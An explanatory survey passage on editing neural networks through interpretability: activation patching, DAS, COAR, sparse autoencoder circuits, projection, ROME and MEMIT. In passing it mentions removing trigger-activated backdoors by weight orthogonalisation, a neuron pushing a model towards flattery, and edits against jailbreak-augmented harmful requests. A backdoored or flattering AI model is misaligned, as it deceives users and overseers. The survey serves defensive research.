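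Activation patching replaces an activation with its value from a different, carefully chosen input. In a typical example from *PatchLens* (2026), the researcher runs the model on "The Eiffel Tower is in", which it completes with "Paris", and stores its activations. The model completes a second prompt, "The Colosseum is in", with "Rome". The researcher then runs the second prompt again, but overwrites one activation, at one layer and word position, with the stored value from the first. If the answer moves towards "Paris", that activation carries information about which landmark the prompt names. Both prompts have the same grammatical form and call for a city, so the patch doesn't disturb the parts of the model that handle grammar. Researchers repeat this for every layer and position, then plot the results to see where the answer moves most.

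Activation patching is also called interchange intervention, causal tracing, resample ablation or causal mediation analysis (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024, *How to use and interpret activation patching*). A finer version, path patching, replaces only what one component passes to another.

"Causal tracing" usually means the variant that Meng and colleagues used for facts, in which they scrambled the subject's name with noise and restored one activation at a time. *Editing Common Sense in Transformers* (2023) divides it into an ordinary run, a noisy run and a noisy run with one activation restored. The last two give that activation's effect:

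effect = P(right answer, noisy run with one activation restored) − P(right answer, noisy run)

Suppose the model gives "Seattle" a probability of 0.90 normally, 0.05 with noise, and 0.45 with noise but one activation restored. The effect of that activation is 0.45 − 0.05 = 0.40. To separate the feed-forward blocks from attention, the researcher repeats the third run while holding the feed-forward outputs at their noisy values. If restoring the activation no longer raises the probability, the earlier increase depended on those blocks.

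*Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (2023) found that the way the prompt is corrupted and the way the output is measured can change which components the method identifies. It also gives tentative evidence that some corruptions push the model into states it does not normally enter. It recommends replacing the prompt's subject with a similar one instead of adding noise.

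Ablation and patching can also miss components that matter, because other parts of the model may compensate. Oskin removed the components that contributed most to a predicted word, in groups of 4, 16 and 64. The word's score fell by only 42 to 50 per cent of the sum of their contributions, because the remaining components compensated for the rest. A component with a good enough backup would look unnecessary if a researcher removed it alone.

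### Patching a subspace

Researchers can also patch a single direction. If v is a direction of length 1, patching from input A into input B gives

patched activation = act_B + (v · act_A − v · act_B) v

Only B's position along v changes. A popular way to find v is distributed alignment search (DAS), which uses gradient descent to learn a direction along which patching produces the desired output.

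Makelov and colleagues showed that this can go wrong in their tiny network. When the input is 1, patching in the value from an input of 5 along the direction halfway between h₁ and h₂ changes the hidden activations from (1, 0, 1) to (3, 2, 1). The output becomes 2 × 2 + 1 = 5, as if the input were 5, but the direction doesn't carry the input. The difference between the two inputs comes from h₁, which the output ignores, and the patch transfers part of it to h₂, which is normally 0. Copying both neurons in full gives (5, 0, 1) and leaves the output at 1.

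They found a similar case in GPT-2 Small. The model had to finish sentences in which Mary and John go to a shop and John then gives something to someone, where the right last word is "Mary". To make the model prefer "John", they patched between versions with the two names in opposite orders. They measured the percentage of its preference for "Mary" that disappeared, so 0 per cent means no change and 100 per cent means the two names score equally on average.

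| What they patched | Preference removed | Answers changed |
|---|---|---|
| Whole feed-forward layer 8 | −8% | 0.0% |
| Direction in that layer learned with DAS | 46.7% | 4.2% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 13.5% | 0.2% |
| Direction in the residual stream learned with DAS | 140.7% | 74.8% |
| The same direction without its disconnected part | 127.5% | 63.1% |

The disconnected part of a direction is the part that the next matrix multiplies to zero. This part can be large in a feed-forward layer. The layer studied here maps 3,072 activations to 768 numbers, so at least three quarters of the dimensions have no effect on its output. Without the disconnected part, the learned direction in the feed-forward layer lost most of its effect, while the one in the residual stream kept nearly all of it. Makelov and colleagues concluded that the residual-stream direction was genuine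 and that the feed-forward direction worked through a dormant pathway.

In *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments*, Wu, Geiger and colleagues (2024), several of whom had developed DAS, object to the word "illusion". They argue that activations naturally vary in ways that the next layer ignores, so a genuine direction will usually have a disconnected part too. On their account, the effect is part of the network's geometry, and a method should be able to find it.

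A counterexample is h₃, which everyone agrees is the real pathway in the tiny network. Removing its disconnected part leaves the vector (0, 0.4, 0.2). Patching along this vector raised the output from 1 to only 1.8 instead of 5, so the test would reject h₃.

However, the counterexample depends on the vector's length, which is about 0.45, whereas Makelov and colleagues define patching for vectors of length 1. With the vector rescaled to length 1, the same patch gives hidden activations of (1, 1.6, 1.8) and an output of exactly 5, so h₃ passes the test. Wu and colleagues write in a footnote that rescaling would strengthen their case, but here it removes the discrepancy. The tiny network still can't show whether the test works, because the misleading mixture of h₁ and h₂ also passes after rescaling. It passes because a network with a single output has only one direction that affects that output.

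Their other objection is that the feed-forward patch changed only 4.2 per cent of answers, which they read as a failure to find anything, since they routinely get much higher figures in their own work, such as 85 per cent. Makelov and colleagues had anticipated this, arguing that several components share the job, so one that consistently removes half of the preference matters even if it rarely changes the answer on its own. It is harder to dismiss the finding that copying everything the layer computed did not move the model towards "John" at all. Makelov and colleagues accept that one could describe the layer as holding two signals that cancel, but even then the layer passes on almost nothing in ordinary use.

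The problem is common. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared DAS with copying the whole activation at 18,221 combinations of layer and sentence region in six small language models, and DAS had a significantly larger effect at 16,489 of them. In one film-review task, copying the whole activation at the verb in layer 10 of Qwen2.5-0.5B moved the answer 9 per cent as far as replacing the entire input did, while copying only the direction DAS had learned moved it 86 per cent as far.

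Patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole activation only if the rest of the activation has the opposite effect. In the tiny network, patching h₁ and h₂ along the halfway direction adds 4 to the output, and patching along the perpendicular direction subtracts 4, so patching both leaves the output unchanged. Tanyel and Ayvaz prove that effects add up like this in any network, to a first approximation. They attribute most of the excess to DAS being trained to make the desired answer as likely as possible. When they trained directions to match the effect of the whole activation instead, the excess almost vanished. They recommend reporting the whole-activation effect beside every learned one, which takes only a few extra runs. An editor who skips this check may still find a direction that controls the output, but has little reason to think that the model uses it.

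### Gradients as a cheap estimate

Patching takes one run per component, and a large model has a great many components. Attribution patching estimates all the effects at once from the gradient, which is the slope of the output with respect to each activation:

effect ≈ (new activation − old activation) × slope

One backward pass through the network gives the slope for every component.

The estimate assumes that the slope stays the same from the old value to the new one, but it often doesn't. Suppose a later layer caps a neuron's contribution at 1 and the neuron's activation is 5. A small change in the activation makes no difference, so the slope and the estimated effect of ablation are both zero. But setting the neuron to zero would remove its whole contribution. Researchers therefore tend to use gradients to make a shortlist and confirm it with real interventions.

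### Component attribution in full

In *Decomposing and Editing Predictions by Modeling Model Computation*, Shah, Ilyas and Mądry (2024) score every component with COAR, a method that ablates many components at a time and then works out how much each one mattered. They applied it mainly to image classifiers, where a component was a convolutional filter or, in a vision transformer, one row of a weight matrix.

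For a given picture, the output of interest is the margin: the score of the correct label minus the highest score of any wrong label. A positive margin means that the classifier is right. COAR picks a random 5 or 10 per cent of the components, sets their weights to zero and records the margin. It repeats this for between 50,000 and 200,000 random subsets, depending on the model. It then fits a linear model to the results:

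margin ≈ b + (sum of w over the components that remain)

Each component gets a number w for each picture. If w is 0.3, the component adds about 0.3 to the margin, and ablating it should lower the margin by about that much. If w is −0.3, the classifier should do better on that picture without the component.

Shah and colleagues tested the scores on new random subsets by measuring the correlation between predicted and actual margins. They compared COAR with a gradient estimate, which is similar to attribution patching, and with ablating one component at a time, which is similar to activation patching.

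| Model | Gradient estimate | One at a time | COAR |
|---|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 0.24 | 0.52 | 0.75 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.17 | 0.34 | 0.65 |
| Vision transformer (ViT-B/16) | 0.54 | 0.65 | 0.76 |

The comparison favours COAR, which learned from subsets of exactly this size, whereas the other methods estimate a component's effect in an otherwise intact network. But an editor who plans to remove dozens of components does need to know the effect of removing them all at once.

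To choose an edit, Shah and colleagues collect a few target pictures, on which they want to change the classifier's behaviour, and a few reference pictures, on which they don't. They compare each component's scores on the two sets with a t-test:

τ = (μ_target − μ_reference) / √(σ²_target / n_target + σ²_reference / n_reference)

Here μ is the component's average score on a set of pictures, σ² is the variance of those scores and n is the number of pictures in the set. A strongly negative τ means that the component consistently hurts performance on the target pictures more than on the reference ones. The editor ablates the k components with the most negative τ to improve the classifier on the target pictures, or the k with the most positive τ to make it worse on them.

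Their best-known test used CLIP, a model that matches pictures with written labels. Text in a picture easily fools CLIP, which may label a household object as a taxi if the word "taxi" appears beside it. On a set of 180 pictures, such attacks cut its accuracy from 95 per cent to 51 per cent when the researchers inserted the text digitally, and to 54 per cent when the attacks were real. They gave COAR 15 pairs of pictures with and without digital text, and ablated the 300 components it picked, 0.4 per cent of the total. On held-back pictures, accuracy rose from 51 to 89 per cent for the digital attacks and from 54 to 86 per cent for the real ones. Accuracy on pictures without misleading text did not fall.

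The result on real attacks is more convincing, because COAR used only synthetic examples. But the set of real attacks is small and uses only a few attack words.

The same procedure worked on several other problems:

| Aim | Components ablated | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ignore a blue square planted in training pictures to mean "airplane" | 25 (1%) | 37% | 84% |
| Improve the worst-served group in Waterbirds, a set of bird pictures | 210 (0.9%) | 64% | 83% |
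| Improve the worst-served group in CelebA, a set of celebrity photographs | 26 (0.1%) | 47% | 85% |
| Forget the category "chain-link fence" | 8 (0.04%) | 66% | 20% |

The CelebA edit lowered accuracy on the whole test set by 5 per cent, while the other edits left overall accuracy roughly unchanged. An edit can harm performance on some inputs without changing the average. In one experiment, the researchers ablated three filters to make a ResNet-50 recognise a ballpoint pen it had mistaken for a keyboard. The average margin stayed the same, but the margin on some pictures of crosswords fell by more than 5 points.

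COAR's main weakness is that it treats the effect of removing several components as the sum of their separate effects. If two components are perfect backups for each other, the output suffers only when both are removed. When 5 per cent of components are removed at random, a subset that removes one of the pair also removes the other only about one time in twenty, so the linear model assigns each component about a twentieth of the damage that losing both would cause. The method also needs a great many runs and a set of examples that isolates the behaviour. Shah and colleagues say that deleting components is probably not the best way to edit a model, and present the edits as a test of whether the scores are useful.

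### Sparse autoencoder features and circuits

COAR scores the filters and weight rows that the architecture happens to have. A sparse autoencoder looks for better units. It takes a list of activations x and computes a much longer list of feature values f, nearly all of them zero. It then rebuilds x by adding up one direction d per active feature:

x ≈ b + f₁d₁ + f₂d₂ + …

Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty for active features. People then name a feature by looking at the text or pictures that activate it most.

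The directions make editing simple. Suppose b is zero and two features are active, one with value 5 and direction (0.6, 0.8), the other with value 1 and direction (1, 0). Together they rebuild the activation (4, 4). Turning off the first means subtracting (3, 4), which leaves (1, 0).

Researchers can also connect features into a circuit, a graph of the features that lead to one output. They estimate each feature's effect on the output, usually with gradients because there may be tens of thousands of features, and discard those with little effect. Then they estimate how much each remaining feature depends on those in earlier layers. If a classifier relies on something it shouldn't, the circuit can reveal this and show which features to remove.

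The reconstruction is never perfect, and this method cannot detect whatever it leaves out. One concept may also be spread over several features, so that deleting one of them has little effect. The names are based only on correlation, so a feature that fires on legal text may be responding to something else that legal text has in common. Oskin confirmed that people can name such features but avoided sparse autoencoders because the autoencoder is a second trained model, which anyone who relies on it also has to understand.

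The size of a circuit depends heavily on how one counts. A transformer's components raise or lower the score of each word, and most of these effects cancel. In Oskin's model, 53 of 46,080 components account for 90 per cent of a typical prediction if opposing effects offset each other. If one adds up the sizes of the effects regardless of sign, it takes 23,971 components to reach 90 per cent.

Interventions support the smaller count. Removing the top 13 components typically changed the prediction, and a search found that a median of 8 could produce the original prediction with every other component at that position set to zero. Eight random components never did so in 115 predictions. But when Oskin started the search from different places, about a fifth of the pairs of circuits had no component in common, so removing one circuit that can produce a behaviour may not stop the behaviour.

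### Reading a component's role from its weights

The methods so far rely on running the model on examples, and a component's role may not show up in the examples that someone picked. Its weights are the same for every input. A feed-forward neuron has a list of input weights, w, and a list of output weights, c. If z is the state that reaches it, the neuron adds

φ(w · z) × c

to the residual stream, where φ is the non-linear function. In principle, then, an editor could read the neuron's role from w and c.

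Oskin tried this on a 12-layer model with GPT-2 Small's design, trained from scratch for the study. Comparing w directly with the model's output vocabulary worked badly, because a middle layer doesn't represent words in the same way as the last one. Oskin instead placed each of 512 common tokens in a range of contexts and averaged the token's state at each layer. Comparing w with these averages identified 58.9 per cent of the eight tokens that most activate a typical neuron, after correcting for chance, compared with 7 per cent for the direct method. The weights were informative only about the few tokens that activate a neuron most strongly, and a list of 256 tokens predicted from them was less accurate than a random list.

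For the output side, Oskin mostly named components from their behaviour, by collecting the predictions each one strongly contributed to. This named nearly half of the components, most of them in later layers. The names are usually grammatical categories, such as negated auxiliary verbs or first names, rather than topics.

A separate experiment tested component names read from the output weights alone. Oskin listed the tokens that a component's output weights favour, multiplied the component's activation by 2, 4 or 8 while the model made a prediction, and checked which tokens' scores rose. The controls were random tokens and the tokens favoured by other components in the test. Over 360 edits at eight depths, multiplying by 4 raised the score of the named tokens by a median of 0.89. The other components' tokens rose by 0.05 and random tokens fell by 0.02. In 97 per cent of cases, the edit changed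 the scores of the named tokens more than those of another component's tokens. Doubling the multiplier roughly doubled the effect, with almost no change in the controls.

This is a good sign that an editor can turn up one component without disturbing the rest, but it is weaker evidence that the names are accurate. The names come from the component's output weights, and turning up the component adds more of those weights to the residual stream, so the favoured tokens should gain almost automatically. The result is still informative because later layers didn't cancel the change, even when Oskin edited the first layer. The experiment does not show that a name describes when the component fires or how it affects later components that use its output, and it covers only one small model.

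## How is the edit itself made?

An editor who has found the right component can fix its activation at a constant, scale it up or down, remove a direction from everything the network computes, or change what a layer outputs for one kind of input. All four changes can be made with extra code at run time or by editing the stored weights.

### Ablation and scaling

A layer multiplies each incoming activation by its own column of weights and adds up the results. With two components,

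y = a₁w₁ + a₂w₂ + b

To ablate component 1, the editor replaces a₁ with a constant c. In zero ablation c is 0, and in mean ablation it is the average of a₁ over a sample of inputs. Either way, the component now contributes cw₁ for every input, so the editor can make the change permanent by deleting w₁ and adding cw₁ to the bias. Suppose w₁ is (2, −1), b is (1, 1) and a₁ averages 5. Zero ablation leaves the bias at (1, 1), while mean ablation changes it to (11, −4).

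*Extracting Interpretable Task-Specific Circuits from Large Language Models for Faster Inference* (2024) strips a model down to the parts that one task needs. Preserving performance required keeping more components when the others were set to zero (zero ablation) than when they were replaced with their average output (mean ablation). This is probably because all components share the residual stream, so zeroing an irrelevant one can give later, relevant ones an unfamiliar input.

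Mean ablation is gentler, but it can leave a fault in place. If a neuron pushes a model towards flattery on almost every input, its average contribution does too, and mean ablation adds that average to the bias.

*Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) instead searches for the constant that damages the model's predictions least. For mean ablation, it calculates a separate average for each position in the text. That works well in an experiment, but a single bias cannot store values that vary with position.

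Scaling multiplies the activation by a number g, called the gain:

a₁′ = g × a₁

A gain of 1 changes nothing, a gain of 0 is zero ablation, and a negative gain reverses the component's effect. To make the change permanent, the editor multiplies w₁ by the gain g, so a gain of 0.5 turns (2, −1) into (1, −0.5). The component still responds to the same inputs and adds the same mixture to the output, but in a different amount. Oskin points out that scaling cannot install an association the model lacks, so it is not what researchers usually mean by writing to a model.

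### Projecting out a direction

An editor can also scale one direction of an activation, as Glass and colleagues did to make answers shorter. If the gain along that direction is zero, the edit is a projection. For an activation h and a direction u of length 1,

h′ = h − u(u · h)

The number u · h measures how far h extends along u, and the formula subtracts exactly that much. Take h = (2, 1) and u = (0.6, 0.8). Then u · h = 1.2 + 0.8 = 2, and

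h′ = (2, 1) − 2 × (0.6, 0.8) = (0.8, −0.6)

The result has no component along u, since 0.6 × 0.8 − 0.8 × 0.6 = 0. The formula requires u to have length 1. With (3, 4), which points the same way but is five times as long, it would subtract 25 times as much as it should.

To make the projection permanent, the editor applies it to the weights that produce h. If a block adds Wz + b to the residual stream, the new weights and bias are

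W′ = W − u(uᵀW)

b′ = b − u(u · b)

Here uᵀW is the row of dot products between u and each column of W, so the formula projects every column as it projected h. The block can then no longer write anything along u, whatever z is. *Removing the NEEDLE in the Haystack* (2026) uses this method, known as weight orthogonalisation, to remove backdoors, hidden behaviours that a trigger in the prompt sets off.

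The editor has to edit every matrix that writes to the residual stream, because the stream is the sum of their outputs. *Identifying and Manipulating Personality Traits in LLMs Through Activation Engineering* (2024) lists these matrices as the token embeddings, the positional embeddings, and the output matrices of the attention and feed-forward blocks. The editor also has to edit their biases, if they have any, in the same way.

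Suppose the editor wants to remove the direction u = (0.6, 0.8) from the residual stream. The embedding writes (2, 1), and a later block adds (0.3, 0.4). If the editor projects u out of the embedding only, the stream holds (0.8, −0.6) + (0.3, 0.4) = (1.1, −0.2), which still has a component of 0.5 along u because the later block put back part of what the edit removed. If the editor also projects u out of that block's output, the block's contribution here falls to zero, because (0.3, 0.4) lies entirely along u.

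For the same reason, *From Behavior to Mechanism* (2026) took a direction found at layer 40 of a language model and projected it out at all 80 layers. The direction was associated with answers the paper calls "derails". Removing it eliminated most of them, though 9 remained in one run and 5 in the other. As a control, the researchers removed a random direction. This changed the text of 42 of 50 answers in one run and 44 of 50 in the other, but the derailing continued, which shows that merely disturbing the text was not enough to stop it.

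A direction that separates bad text from good may also contain information the model needs. In *Model Editing as a Robust and Denoised variant of DPO* (2024), researchers looked for a toxic subspace in the differences between a model's activations on toxic and non-toxic text. These differences also contained general information about grammar and meaning, concentrated in their average direction, so the researchers removed that direction from the differences before calculating the projection. If a difference is (3, 1) and the average direction is (1, 0), this leaves (0, 1) as the direction to project out. They applied the projection only to the feed-forward blocks' output matrices, so the attention blocks could still write to the toxic subspace.

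### A layer as a memory

A projection applies the same operation to every input. Changing one fact requires an edit that strongly affects some inputs and barely affects others.

Bau, Liu and colleagues (2020), in *Rewriting a Deep Generative Model*, developed an edit of this kind for GANs. The lead author is again David Bau. They used an idea from the 1970s, which is to treat a matrix as a memory. The input is a key k, the output is a value v, and multiplying by the matrix looks up the value:

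v ≈ Wk

If all the keys have length 1 and are at right angles to one another, the matrix

W = v₁k₁ᵀ + v₂k₂ᵀ + …

returns each value exactly, because every other term in the sum becomes zero. A layer with 512 inputs has room for only 512 such keys. With more keys than that, the best matrix returns values that are only approximately right, and changing one of them usually affects others.

In a GAN, a key is the list of channel activations at one place in the picture, and the value is the small patch of activations that the layer produces there. Bau and colleagues built an interface that lets a user choose both. In one example, a user copied a rider's helmet, pasted it onto a horse's head and marked four other horses' heads to show where the change should apply. After the edit, the generator put hats on horses of various sizes and poses, though its training pictures had no horses with hats.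 A typical edit took about eight seconds on one graphics processor.

They also compared the method with zero ablation. A generator of church pictures sometimes added text that resembled the watermarks on stock photographs. The table shows how many of 1,000 pictures had visible text in the middle or at the bottom:

| Edit | Middle | Bottom |
|---|---|---|
| None | 64 | 26 |
| 30 channels set to zero | 0 | 6 |
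| 60 channels set to zero | 0 | 4 |
| One association rewritten | 0 | 0 |

Setting 60 channels to zero also began to distort the churches, presumably because the generator used those channels for more than text. Rewriting the association removed all the text and changed little else. Bau and colleagues had set the new value using a picture that ablation had cleaned, so the rewrite also worked on pictures where ablation had failed.

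### Deriving the rank-one update

Meng and colleagues adapted this method to language models and called it Rank-One Model Editing, or ROME. They used it to change the field a model gave for Pierre Curie to medicine. In ROME, W is the second matrix in a feed-forward block. Its input, the key, is the list of the block's neuron activations, and its output, the value, is what the block adds to the residual stream.

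Let the columns of K be the keys that the layer already handles and the columns of V their values. The derivation assumes that training chose W to make the total squared error of WK − V as small as possible. At the minimum, the derivative is zero, which gives

W KKᵀ = VKᵀ

The editor wants a new matrix Ŵ that keeps this error as small as possible while returning the new value v* for the key k*. The requirement Ŵk* = v* adds a term with an unknown list of numbers, Λ:

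Ŵ KKᵀ = VKᵀ + Λk*ᵀ

Subtracting the first equation from the second cancels VKᵀ. With C = KKᵀ, this leaves

(Ŵ − W)C = Λk*ᵀ

Ŵ = W + Λ(C⁻¹k*)ᵀ

The requirement that Ŵk* = v* then determines Λ:

Λ = (v* − Wk*) / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

The edit adds a rank-one matrix, which is one column multiplied by one row. V no longer appears in the formula, so the editor does not need to know what the layer has stored. The edit needs only C from the old keys, and Meng and colleagues estimated C once from a sample of Wikipedia text.

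To get k*, they ran the model on the subject's name, preceded each time by one of 50 short random passages, and averaged the neuron activations at the name's last token. To get v*, they used gradient descent to find an output for the block that would make the model give the new answer. They also penalised changes to the model's predictions after "Pierre Curie is a", to preserve how it represents the subject in general. The optimisation changes only v*, and the weights change afterwards in a single step.

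### A worked example

Let W and C both be the identity matrix, so that the layer returns its input unchanged. The editor wants the key (1, 0) to return (0, 1). The difference between the new value and the old one is (0, 1) − (1, 0) = (−1, 1), and (C⁻¹k*) · k* = 1, so Λ = (−1, 1). The edited matrix is

Ŵ = [1 0; 0 1] + [−1 0; 1 0] = [0 0; 1 1]

with semicolons separating the rows. Three inputs show what it does:

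| Input | Output before | Output after |
|---|---|---|
| (1, 0) | (1, 0) | (0, 1) |
| (0, 1) | (0, 1) | (0, 1) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | (0.6, 0.8) | (0, 1.4) |

The edit works on its target and leaves the key at right angles to it alone. But it also changes the output for (0.6, 0.8), which nobody asked for. The update formula explains why. For any input x,

Ŵx = Wx + s(v* − Wk*)

s = ((C⁻¹k*) · x) / ((C⁻¹k*) · k*)

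s is the share of the change that x receives. It is 1 for the target key, 0 for (0, 1) and 0.6 for (0.6, 0.8), whose output moves by 0.6 × (−1, 1). In a real model, two physicists probably have similar keys, so an edit to one partly applies to the other. This fits Meng and colleagues' observation that edits are most likely to spread to neighbouring subjects.

An edit can also change the model's answers to other questions about the same subject. A language model like GPT reads from left to right, so when a prompt begins with a subject's name, the key at the end of the name is the same whatever the prompt goes on to ask, and the new value enters the stream in full every time. Pan, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Precise Localization of Memories*, found that models edited with ROME or its successor MEMIT often gave the new answer to other questions about the same subject. For example, after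 an edit that makes Los Angeles the next Olympic host city, the model should still answer "every four years" rather than "Los Angeles" when asked how often the Games take place.

Older tests missed much of this because they mainly checked other subjects. Pan and colleagues' tests barely check other subjects, since fewer than 1 per cent of their specificity prompts change the subject.

### What the key covariance does

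The matrix C, often called the key covariance, records which directions the old keys use most. When C is the identity, the old keys use all directions equally and the edit points along k*. Otherwise, multiplying k* by C⁻¹ turns the edit away from heavily used directions.

Suppose k* is (1, 1), and the old keys have a total squared size of 1 in the first coordinate and 9 in the second. Then C⁻¹k* = (1, 1/9), and (C⁻¹k*) · k* = 10/9. The output for the input (1, 0) shifts by 90 per cent of the change made at k*, and the output for (0, 1) shifts by 10 per cent. Without C, each would shift by half. The target still gets its new value in full, but most of the side effects fall on inputs that the layer rarely receives.

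This protects typical inputs but may not protect rare ones. A little-known physicist whose name rarely appears in the Wikipedia sample contributes almost nothing to C. If that physicist's key is close to Pierre Curie's, the formula does little to stop the edit from affecting the physicist too.

Bau and colleagues found that restricting the direction of an edit reduced unwanted changes but also weakened the intended one. They edited one layer of a face generator to produce more open-mouthed smiles, with and without the restriction. Before the edit, 78.4 per cent of faces smiled. The restricted edit raised this to 84.4 per cent and the unrestricted edit to 90.9 per cent, but without the restriction a measure of unwanted change outside the mouth rose from 0.04 to 0.30.

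However, the restriction limits both the rank of the edit and its direction, and the limit on rank may account for most of the benefit. Brown, Godfrey and colleagues (2023), in *Robustness of Edited Neural Networks*, tested this on image classifiers by adding a low-rank matrix and letting gradient descent choose both of its factors, without using C. They concluded that much of the rewriting method's effectiveness came from low rank alone. But their simpler edits lost more accuracy when the test images were blurred or otherwise corrupted, so the derived direction may still be useful.

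The mathematics requires only a matrix, so it also applies beyond GANs and transformers. *Editing a classifier by rewriting its prediction rules* (2021) extended the method to image classifiers, and *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used ROME on Mamba, a non-transformer language model. *Attribution-Guided Model Rectification of Unreliable Neural Network Behaviors* (2026) uses the same C⁻¹k* update. In its example, a classifier fails to recognise cars with wooden wheels, and an editor can repair the classifier by associating the wheels with the activations for "car".

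### Writing many facts at once

ROME inserts one fact at a time, and later edits can damage earlier ones. Suppose an editor has changed the value for (1, 0) and then uses ROME to change the value for (0.6, 0.8). If C is still the identity, s is 0.6 for the first key, so the first key's value also shifts by 60 per cent of the second change. If the editor keeps reusing the original C, the formula does not protect the facts inserted since. Meng, Sen Sharma and colleagues found in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) that ROME did well with up to 10 facts but had begun to deteriorate by 32.

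Their own method, MEMIT, calculates all the edits together. It looks for the matrix with the smallest total error on the old keys and the new ones, which leads to the update

Δ = RK₁ᵀ(C₀ + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

The columns of K₁ are the new keys, and each column of R is the difference between a new value and what the layer currently returns. C₀ has the same role as C and equals λ times the average of kkᵀ over a sample of ordinary text. A typical λ is 15,000, which is equivalent to weighing the new facts against 15,000 old keys.

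ROME forces the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT balances fitting the new value against preserving the old ones. In the worked example, with C₀ as the identity, the matrix in brackets has 2 and 1 on its diagonal. The update is then half the size of ROME's, and the layer maps the key (1, 0) to (0.5, 0.5) instead of (0, 1). A larger λ would protect the old keys more and change this output less. When only a few facts were inserted, ROME generalised better than MEMIT to new wordings but was slightly less specific. Meng and colleagues attribute this to ROME fitting the new value exactly while MEMIT only approximates it.

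MEMIT also divides the work among several layers. In GPT-J, causal tracing had implicated the feed-forward blocks in layers 3 to 8. For each fact, the researchers first found the state z that the residual stream should have after layer 8, at the last token of the subject's name. They then edited the layers in order, asking layer l to supply

(z − current state after layer 8) / (8 − l + 1)

If the difference is 6 units at the start, the researchers edit layer 3 to supply a sixth of it. That leaves 5 units, so they edit layer 4 to supply a fifth of those, and so on until layer 8, which they edit to supply whatever remains. Each layer therefore contributes about 1 unit. They rerun the model after each edit because changing layer 3 alters the keys that reach layer 4. Rerunning it also lets later edits make up for any shortfall. They spread the change across layers because earlier work had found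 smaller weight changes to be more robust.

MEMIT inserted 10,000 facts into GPT-J in about seven and a half hours. Its advantage comes from inserting facts as a batch, and may be lost when corrections arrive one at a time. When *Model Editing at Scale leads to Gradual and Catastrophic Forgetting* (2024) used MEMIT to edit one fact after another, the model's answers about neighbouring subjects steadily got worse, as they had with ROME.

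### Writing to single neurons

ROME's key involves every neuron in a block. Pan and colleagues edit only a few. They score each neuron by multiplying its activation at the end of the prompt by the amount its output weights raise the old answer's score. They then add a vector, found by gradient descent, to the output weights of the highest-scoring neurons. If neuron i has activation aᵢ and its vector is zᵢ, the edit adds

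a₁z₁ + a₂z₂ + …

to the block's output, so it has no effect on inputs that leave those neurons at zero. By the end of the prompt, the model has also processed the question, which may be why this method was better than ROME at leaving other facts about the subject alone.

Oskin wrote an association into a neuron that the model barely used, giving the neuron input weights that respond to one common token, A, and output weights that favour another, B. Where A appeared, B rose from 578th to first among the model's predictions. Elsewhere, B's average rank hardly changed, from 778th to 782nd, and the model's error on new text rose by 0.25%. A neuron's non-linear function can keep it almost inactive when the input only weakly matches its weights, whereas ROME's linear update has no such threshold. But a link between two tokens in a small model is much simpler than a fact about a person.

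### What each edit assumes

Ablation assumes that the model can do without everything else the component does, which is a strong assumption for a neuron that responds to several unrelated things. Scaling assumes that the component already does the right thing on the right inputs, but too strongly or too weakly.

Projection assumes that a behaviour uses the same direction at every layer where the editor removes it, and that nothing important shares that direction. *From Behavior to Mechanism* offers some evidence that the direction is stable. The researchers estimated it separately from each half of their examples, and the two estimates had a cosine similarity of 0.82, where 1 means identical. Some answers still derailed after the edit, so this direction was not the whole cause.

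ROME's update formula can be derived without assuming that training left W as the best possible memory for its keys and values. The original derivation seems to rely on that assumption, which is doubtful, but minimising the total squared change in the layer's outputs on the old keys, subject to Ŵk* = v*, gives the same formula. The edit does require a key that reliably appears when the fact is relevant, and a value that later layers will turn into the right answer.

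This kind of edit also requires the behaviour to be a lookup from one thing to another. The lookup runs in one direction, so changing "Tim Cook is the CEO of Apple" does not change "The CEO of Apple is Tim Cook". Meng and colleagues say the second statement requires its own edit. They did not study mathematical knowledge, spatial reasoning or procedural knowledge, where it is much less clear what the key and the value would be.

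## Which behaviours have been changed this way?

Researchers have edited components to stop a classifier from relying on gender, and to make language models less toxic, more truthful, briefer in their reasoning and more likely to refuse harmful requests. These behaviours are harder to edit than facts, because an edit to a fact can use the name of the fact's subject as its key, while a model can be toxic or long-winded in response to almost any prompt.

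In *Steer2Edit*, Sun, Yan and colleagues (2026) used AlphaEdit, a method for editing facts, to associate harmful prompts with refusal in LLaMA-2-7B-Chat, a language model from 2023. AlphaEdit rewrites associations in one feed-forward block, much as ROME does, but avoids directions that a sample of ordinary prompts uses. They tested the model on harmful requests to which automated attacks had added text designed to get past its safety training. It refused 49.9 per cent of these before the edit and 50.3 per cent afterwards. Sun and colleagues blame both the restriction on the edit's direction and the use of a single layer, but the test doesn't separate the two. Other edits have done better by changing components across many layers, or in a final layer that every input passes through.

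### Removing gender from a job classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks et al., 2024) introduced SHIFT, a method for repairing a classifier trained on biased data. The standard test uses Bias in Bios, a collection of professional biographies, and the classifier has to predict each person's job. In the biased training set, gender and job are correlated. If, for example, every nurse is a woman and every professor is a man, a classifier that learned only to detect gender would get every training example right. More training on the same biographies would not correct it, because nothing in them favours detecting the job over detecting gender.

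SHIFT gets the missing information from people. Researchers find the circuit of sparse autoencoder features behind the classifier's predictions. Someone then looks at what each feature responds to and judges whether it is relevant to the job. They would reject a feature that fires on "she" but keep one that fires on descriptions of hospital work. The researchers set the rejected features to zero. COAR needs example pictures that isolate the fault, and nobody could find such examples in a training set like this one.

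*Decoding Dark Matter* (2024), which builds on SHIFT, reports that the edited classifier named the right job for 88.5 per cent of people overall and 76.0 per cent of the group it served worst. The classifier predicted gender with 54.0 per cent accuracy, close to the 50 per cent expected from guessing. Removing the features accounted for most of the improvement. The paper compares SHIFT with other targeted methods, one of which ablates up to 200 of the neurons most responsible for the use of gender. Replacing the general-purpose autoencoder with one specialised in rarer concepts raised accuracy for the worst-served group by a further 12.5 per cent.

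The main practical burden is reading the features. *Scalable Circuit Learning for Interpreting Large Language Models* (2026) repeated the task on three language models with CircuitLasso, which selects features by training a sparse linear classifier on them. CircuitLasso needed fewer features than SHIFT and much less computing time, especially on large models.

### Making a classifier forget churches

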